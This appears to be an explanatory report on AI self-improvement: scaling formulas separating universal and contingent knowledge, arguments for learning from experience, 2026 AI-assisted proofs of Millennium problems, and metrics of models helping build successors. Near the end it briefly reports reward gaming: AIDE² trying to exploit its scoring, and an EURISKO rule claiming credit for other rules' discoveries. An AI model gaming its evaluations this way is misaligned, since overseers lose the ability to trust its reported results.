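Cowsik and colleagues explain these results by distinguishing two things a model learns from ordinary data. Universal structure consists of patterns that appear in many sources, such as repetition, counting and nesting. Contingent information is specific to one world or source.

The rules of arithmetic are universal, and a network trained on enough programs will learn addition whether or not anyone has written about it. The date of a British general election depends on when the prime minister calls it, so no program can derive it. Many facts require both computation and observation. US law puts congressional elections on the Tuesday after the first Monday in November. Given this rule and a calendar, a program can compute the date of the 2026 election, 3 November, but legislators chose the rule, so a model has to get it from outside data.

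The researchers express the split by changing a standard formula for a model's loss, in which one term depends on the amount of training data. They divide that term in two:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ.

- E is the loss that remains even for the best possible predictor.
- A/N^α is the loss due to the model's limited size, where N is its number of weights.
- B/D_c^β is the loss due to missing contingent information, where D_c is the effective amount the model has received.
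- C/D_u^γ is the loss due to missing universal structure, where D_u is the effective amount of that.

A, B, C and the exponents are constants. Self-play adds nothing to D_c, so the third term stays fixed. If D_u grows as T^η, where T is the amount of self-play, the last term shrinks as T^(−γη), a power law like the one in the experiment.

For example, suppose the four terms are 0.8, 0.2, 2 and 2 (invented numbers), for a loss of 5, and γη is 0.25. Sixteen times as much self-play halves the last term, so the loss falls to 4. With 256 times as much, it falls to 3.5. It cannot fall below 3 unless the model grows or receives contingent information.

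The formula is a reasonable way to think about the results, but the results don't confirm it. The power law follows from assuming that D_u grows as a power of T, and nobody has measured D_c and D_u separately. The formula also fails for self-play if read literally, because D_c is zero there and the third term would be infinite.

Ordinary text supplies both kinds of information, and as the data grow, the term that shrinks more slowly determines the measured exponent. Since self-play and direct training have similar exponents, the researchers cautiously suggest that universal structure accounts for an important part of what models gain from more natural data. This evidence is indirect, because the self-play exponent also depends on how quickly the program-writer finds new structure, which has no counterpart in training on web text.

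The tests supplied some contingent information. A predictor that has never seen English can notice partway through a page that "t" is often followed by "h" and use this for the rest of the page. Part of its score on text therefore reflects how quickly it learns from what it reads. A model with unlimited room for input could in theory learn any subject this way, but it would still be learning from observation.

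### The case for acting in the world

A third view holds that computation is not enough and that a system must act in the world and observe the results to keep improving. Silver and Sutton (2025) make the best-known case for this view in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that developers have used, or soon will have used, most of the human data that could improve a strong model, and that those data don't contain new theorems or technologies. They also argue that a fixed method of generating synthetic data won't be enough, because a model that keeps improving will outgrow it.

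The strongest argument for this view is that calculation cannot show which of two consistent theories describes the world. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity are both consistent, and a closed system could calculate that the Sun should bend passing starlight by about 0.87 seconds of arc under Newton's theory and 1.75 under Einstein's. To find out which was right, astronomers had to measure the bending, which they first did during the solar eclipse of 1919.

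Silver and Sutton extend this to methods of reasoning. A model trained on human thought from 1,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in religious terms, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. Silver and Sutton write that a model becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge" without this kind of contact with the world.

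Passive observation would not be enough, because recorded data contain only the results of what other people happened to try. If every patient in a hospital's records received the standard dose of a drug, no analysis of those records can establish what half the dose would have done. An agent that chooses its own experiments can test the case it is least sure about.

Silver and Sutton argue that rewards should also come from the world. An expert who scores a cake recipe by reading it is guessing at the result, so training against that score cannot discover a good recipe that the expert undervalues. A person who eats the cake can report how it tasted. For broader goals, they suggest a network that combines several measurements into one reward, such as heart rate, sleep and steps taken for someone who wants to get fitter. The person's satisfaction would be used to correct the formula over time.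 They acknowledge this does not guarantee that the reward matches what people want. Measured results can also be exploited. For example, a tutor rewarded for exam scores might teach only what is on the exam.

Silver and Sutton's main example, however, is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for formal mathematics. It started with about 100,000 proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. Like AlphaZero's games, the new proofs required only computation, not observation of the world. Silver and Sutton also write that earlier reinforcement learning systems, trained in simulators with exact rewards, did not extend to open-ended problems in the real world. The best evidence for learning beyond human knowledge therefore comes from subjects whose rules a computer can run, and it is weaker for the subjects where their argument for observation is strongest.

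Acting in the world is also slow. AlphaZero played about 1,360 games of chess per second during training, whereas a drug trial can take years. Silver and Sutton regard this delay as a possible safety benefit because it could limit how fast an AI system improves itself, but that limit would also make the method less useful.

### Companies founded on the idea

Both men have since started companies. Silver left Google DeepMind and launched Ineffable Intelligence in London, which aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, the largest seed investment ever made in Europe, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). Four of the six cofounders who joined him had worked with him at DeepMind. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) calls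 the company "anti-LLM" and reports that it is building "superlearners".

Sutton founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed, a former student, to build agents that never stop learning. *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview with the two from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, summarises their "big world hypothesis" that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it is always approximate and needs constant updating. They consider synthetic data "a big mistake". If the hypothesis is right, a simulator will always leave out something that matters, which is a good reason to keep observing. But this does not show that synthetic data are useless, since universal structure does not go out of date.

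One early result that bears on the argument comes from Induction Labs, whose model trained on experience it gathered by exploring on its own. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) reports that the model outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of computer terminal work. The result covers only one benchmark, and a terminal is itself a computed environment.

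### Whether experience counts as external data

Human data are records of what people wrote or did, and they usually exist before training starts. Experience consists of an agent's own actions and their consequences, so it changes as the agent improves. The two overlap because people can be part of what an agent experiences. Silver and Sutton give the example of a dog, which learns entirely from experience, much of which involves humans.

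Experience is external when the observations come from outside the system. AlphaZero's and AlphaProof's observations come from inside it, because fixed rules determine them. The same is true of a Python interpreter's output, although Absolute Zero calls its interpreter "a real environment" and compares the feedback to the way people learn from the world. An interpreter cannot reveal a new fact about the world the way a thermometer, a patient or a customer can.

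A useful test for external data is whether developers could copy the whole environment into a sealed system before training without losing anything. They could do this with the rules of chess but not with a hospital. By this test, an agent that runs medical experiments receives external data, even if no person wrote any of its training text. Training without human data is therefore different from training without external data, and Silver and Sutton argue only for relying heavily on experience in place of human data.

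The Socratic learning that Schaul describes takes place inside a sealed system. He asks readers to imagine a circle of philosophers debating undisturbed for thousands of years, and what knowledge they might produce. They could get very far in mathematics, but they would learn nothing about events outside their circle.

There is little disagreement on this point. Cowsik and colleagues also write that facts about a particular world have to come from interaction with it, and they do not present self-play as a replacement for natural data. The dispute is about how much of the knowledge that makes a model useful is contingent, and their formula cannot settle this until someone finds a way to measure contingent and computable knowledge separately.

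### Outside inputs in six systems

None of the six systems in the table observes the world during training, and all of them use reward formulas and update rules that people wrote. They differ most in their starting weights. Four begin with a pretrained model, so they start with a lot of contingent information. AlphaZero and Self-Play Pretraining begin with random weights and have almost no information about the world.

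Some of the remaining inputs are easier to remove than others. Chu and colleagues suggest that a judge built from the same base model as J-Zero's other two roles could replace the separate reward model. AlphaZero, by contrast, needs the rules of the game because they define what it is learning. Its exploration also depends slightly on the game, because Silver and colleagues scaled the random noise in its move choices to the typical number of legal moves.

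| System | Starting weights | Source of problems | Source of the score | Other outside influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Random | Games against itself | Rules of the game | Board format and noise level set for each game |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens | About 80,000 problems supplied by DeepSeek | Known answers and program tests | Prompt template |
| Absolute Zero | Pretrained | Its own proposer | Python interpreter | Three task types and one starting program |
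| R-Zero | Pretrained | Its own proposer | Majority vote of the solver's answers | Target difficulty of 50% and a penalty for repetition |
| J-Zero | Pretrained | Its own proposer | Judge first trained on human preferences, then updated in the loop | Benchmark scores decide which round to keep |
| Self-Play Pretraining | Random | Its own program-writer | Output of a universal machine, and the predictor's gradients | Settings tuned on web text and DNA |

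## What current systems achieve and what people still supply

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved new theorems, including ones that settled two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. These proofs are the clearest evidence that a language model can produce knowledge its training data did not contain. None of them came from a closed loop, because each system started from a model pretrained on human mathematics, and people chose the problem and provided the checker and the computing power. The results differ mainly in how much people steered the work.

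### The Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The prize problem asks whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth can develop a singularity, meaning its speed grows without limit in finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes an effort that company researchers launched on 1 September, after hearing rumours that two of the Millennium problems had been solved. They assigned groups of AI agents to all the open Millennium problems and to some easier problems. Two of the four versions of the official Navier–Stokes problem require a proof that flows stay smooth, and the other two require a proof that they can break down. Staff gave the opposing versions to separate groups. The agents could run code and read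 a stored copy of the internet, so they had access to published mathematics beyond what their weights held.

Staff also redirected the search after it began. One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and found a singularity that needs no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler solution in their prompts. Later it used its programming tool, Codex, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. The agents finished the proof about 88 hours after the first ones started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it.

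The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once. Solving the problem took about 130 billion output tokens, about 15 million times as many as DeepSeek's R1 generated for an average competition problem. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the tokens used for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, though OpenAI used a stronger internal model whose running costs it has not published.

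It is less clear whether other people's unpublished ideas contributed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on the same family of problems, extending a method by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The method builds a solution by adding small, rapidly varying corrections one after another, and the slower parts of the flow amplify each correction until it dominates (Tao, 2026). According to Scientific American, Buckmaster took up this approach about a year earlier and worked through it with Alpöge and Anthropic's models. By 15 August they had found a singularity for the Euler equations, in their case with a smooth outside force.

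OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw this work before its release, and that the proofs differ significantly. It conceded in its announcement that de-identified data from the pair's use of OpenAI products might have helped improve its models, though it considered this unlikely. The company has since said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. The dispute shows that it is hard in practice to establish what a commercial model discovered alone, because its users can also be a source of external data.

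In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved that a singularity can form without any outside force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes their strategy as one that experts had expected to work. The strategy is to use a computer to construct an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies close by. AI did much of the work, but it followed an approach that people had already outlined.

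### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. This gives the best possible control over how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge announced a proof, made with Claude, on 20 November 2026.

Partial results came first. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had raised the share of zeros known to satisfy it from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%, building on decades of research by mathematicians. In October, an AI system proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had already analyzed that proof. Alpöge's timeline starts on 6 October with a result from OpenAI and ends on 16 November, so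 one company's AI-generated result was among the inputs to another's.

The proof is based on a method that Stepanov used for an analogous problem about curves over finite number systems. That method relies on multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial equals zero at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says that he was combining two ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work to the right full-scale version. Claude then proposed imitating multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. For a sum over the primes up to X, the chain has about √X links, or about 1,000 if X is a million. Alpöge writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

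This division of labour makes it hard to credit the proof to Alpöge or Claude alone. Alpöge supplied a direction that few people could have, and he credits Claude with the decisive idea. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who thinks the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. The proof is new, but Claude learned the mathematics it uses from what people had written. A 2026 post by Grey Enlightenment, which argues that an ordinary paid subscription would not have been enough for the proof, points out that Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power he used.

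People supplied the checker as well. Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines containing some 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains that the final theorem uses the existing definition of the hypothesis from Mathlib, a mathematics library that volunteers wrote in Lean. Other programs confirmed that nobody had changed this definition to make the theorem easier to prove. Lean's own checker accepted the proof, as did four others written independently.

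Nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the proof from start to finish. The written version runs to about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). Alpöge admitted that his earlier figure of 250,000 was a joke. The proof shows that a checker can certify new knowledge that no person has followed, so human understanding need not limit how fast a self-improving system accumulates results. Schaul imagined a closed system that would reach the same theorem by collecting its own lemmas, but without a mathematician to choose the route.

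### Results that needed little guidance

Other projects needed much less human steering. In August, Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. People occasionally commented on priorities or encouraged the agents, but Anthropic says they "wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement" of the goal. Agents working in parallel wrote the intermediate statements, checked each other's work and proved the statements. Andrew Wiles had already published a proof in 1995, so the agents didn't have to work out whether the theorem was true or find a general approach to proving it.

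In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of results, including new theorems. One result in computer science was the proof that random coin flips add nothing to what a program with logarithmic memory can compute. Torres cites a report by Konstantin Kakaes of *Quanta Magazine* that most of the results came from a single prompt, which is far less direction than Alpöge gave Claude over several months. But the prompt supplied a question that people had already found worth asking. The report's claim about most of the results also does not establish how OpenAI obtained this particular proof, and the number of successes does not show how many other problems the model tried and failed to solve.

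When a model writes a proof in both English and Lean, the two can also differ. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, whose paper Torres summarises, found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to its written one. The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but it does not certify the written argument that a person would learn from.

A discovery counts as self-improvement only if it makes the system better. OpenAI switched its agents to a further-trained model during the Navier–Stokes search, but that training was a separate process that had begun before the search.

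### Models that help build their successors

AI companies run a larger loop in which current models help develop the next ones. Four published figures describe this loop, and each measures something narrower than recursive self-improvement.

| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 80% of Anthropic's merged code (May 2026) | Share of the code accepted into the company's software | How much faster the research went |
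| Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research and development (September 2026) | Share of the work where Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction | Whether Claude could choose the tasks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% on OpenAI's RSI Index (July 2026) | Combined score on tasks from AI development | How hard the tasks are and how much each one counts |
| Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before (November 2026) | Rate of progress on well-specified tasks | Whether each gain makes the next one easier |

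The 80% figure comes from an Anthropic essay that Chen and colleagues cite. They treat the essay as a way of framing the subject and not as evidence. A large share of the code need not mean a large gain in speed. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s).

Suppose writing code takes 40% of a project's time and AI makes the coding ten times as fast. The whole project then runs 1.56 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would run only 1.67 times as fast, because the other 60% of the work would take as long as before.

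"Leading" research is also less independent than it sounds. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), Anthropic counts Claude as leading when it can complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" under human supervision. A person therefore still sets the task and usually has to decide what to do with the result.

OpenAI's index covers work such as finding faults in research systems, speeding up GPU code, improving training recipes and helping to improve another model. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 57.9%, up from 41.7% for GPT-5.5, suggests that it is more useful in AI research, as OpenAI defines it. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese overview of self-improving AI, points out that OpenAI has not published the full tasks, their weights or the formula that combines them. The score is therefore neither a pass rate nor a measure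 of progress towards recursive self-improvement.

METR's estimate is the most informative of the four because it concerns the speed of progress itself and comes from outside Anthropic. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used internal data to compare recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. It concluded that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

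Even a confirmed doubling of research speed would not show whether the process is recursive. Better tools, like a faster computer, could double the speed once without leading to further increases.

### AlphaEvolve, A-Evolve-Training and AIDE²

In AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each new version, and the best versions go into later prompts. People choose the problem and write the evaluator. Javier Gómez-Serrano and other mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on 8, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Gómez-Serrano thinks an expert in the relevant area might have obtained any one of these results within months, so the system's strength lay mainly in covering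 so many areas.

Google DeepMind also used AlphaEvolve on its own software. One of the changes it found reduced the training time for Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve itself uses, by about 1%. The system therefore helped to build its successor, but if every later version found another 1%, it would take 69 rounds to halve the training time. Faster training also does not by itself make the resulting model better at finding further speedups.

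A-Evolve-Training automated more of the work. Over four rounds, it developed the training for a 30-billion-weight model and reached a score of 0.86, just below the best human entry's 0.87. It also detected that its own metric had gone wrong, which is useful for a system that works unsupervised. However, the score measures how well the trained model performs its task, not whether the system became better at improving models.

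AIDE², from July 2026, ran unattended for eight days and selected seven successive improved versions. The gains carried over to tasks it had not seen. Hidden tests reduced its attempts to exploit the scoring but did not eliminate them. According to Huxiu's overview, AIDE² shows that a system can make lasting improvements without supervision within boundaries that people set, but it does not show that later versions were better at producing the next improvement. The overview also reports that most agents still leave the core learning algorithm unchanged on the AI4AI-Bench test.

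Researchers tried to build systems that could revise their own way of improving long before language models existed. EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built in 1981, used rules of thumb to solve problems and could also rewrite those rules. It designed fleets that won a national space-battle game championship in 1981 and 1982. But one rule earned nearly the highest rating by adding its own name to the credits for other rules' discoveries. EURISKO could change how it improved, but it could not rate those changes reliably enough to tell which ones helped.

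None of the three recent experiments shows that the improved system became better at making further improvements. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, the survey by Wu, Xu and colleagues, lists independent validation, feedback quality and interactions between successive updates among the main constraints on such work.

### Why AI research is not a closed loop

Automated AI research can draw on external data at any time, including feedback from users. Huxiu reports that Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, uses an agent system called AgentX to propose changes, write the code and compare the old and new versions on Kuaishou's live service. Users' reactions help determine which version is better, and the system could not have produced that data through computation alone.

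Some AI research could be done inside a sealed system. When a program trains a small network on stored data and measures the network's loss, the result depends only on the code, the data and the machine. The system might find a better training algorithm this way without learning anything new about the world. It would still need a measure of success, and someone outside would have to check whether the improved model was more useful to people.

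### The dispute over compute and research questions

The laboratories expect people to do a shrinking share of the work. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, but said that it should not necessarily pursue rapid recursive self-improvement. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, said that people are "gradually getting less and less in the loop". In November Anthropic said that it had met its safety threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expects from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

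John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, is more sceptical in the ABC News report. He thinks a kind of recursive self-improvement has been under way for years, because developers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. Attempts to have models train better models have so far brought minor improvements and no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, replies that companies are now much closer to such leaps. He expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the work, because it operates much faster than people, and he considers the project extremely dangerous.

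Compute is the main physical limit. Suppose experiments on a fixed set of machines take half of a research project's time, and AI does everything else ten times as fast. By the formula above, the project runs only 1.8 times as fast, and it can never run more than twice as fast, however fast the AI becomes. Chen and colleagues count compute among the constraints that researchers can measure with current evidence.

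The counterargument is that better researchers need fewer experiments. If the AI in this example also chose its experiments well enough to halve the time they take, the project would run 3.3 times as fast. Discoveries like AlphaEvolve's also reduce the compute each experiment needs. The outcome depends on whether AI reduces the need for compute faster than the remaining problems increase it. None of the four published figures measures this.

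Mathematics may give too favourable an impression here. Checking a finished proof takes relatively little work, as with the 17 hours that GPT-6 Astra needed for Navier–Stokes. A new idea for training a large model may look good in small tests but fail at full scale, and finding out can take an expensive run of weeks or months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should extend to anything "you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. That is plausible for tasks such as speeding up GPU code, where a program can measure success in seconds. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, writes that the proof may foreshadow faster progress in AI, but that such ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

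People also still choose most of the research questions. Chen and colleagues divide this bottleneck into two parts. The first is evaluation, since a system that could reliably evaluate its results could also learn which research directions are productive. The second is deciding what deserves to be evaluated, which better evaluation does not help with. They also cite a finding of "scientific amnesia", in which automated research systems improve their behaviour from one project to the next but accumulate no knowledge of research methods.

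The Navier–Stokes search involved both kinds of decision. Moving agents to the problem after the Euler result was a response to visible success, and a program could probably learn to respond in the same way. Deciding that the Millennium problems were worth several million dollars of computation relied on a list that mathematicians had drawn up in 2000. It is hard for outsiders to judge how well the companies' own systems can make such decisions because, as Chen and colleagues note, outsiders see the most advanced work only through what the laboratories choose to publish.
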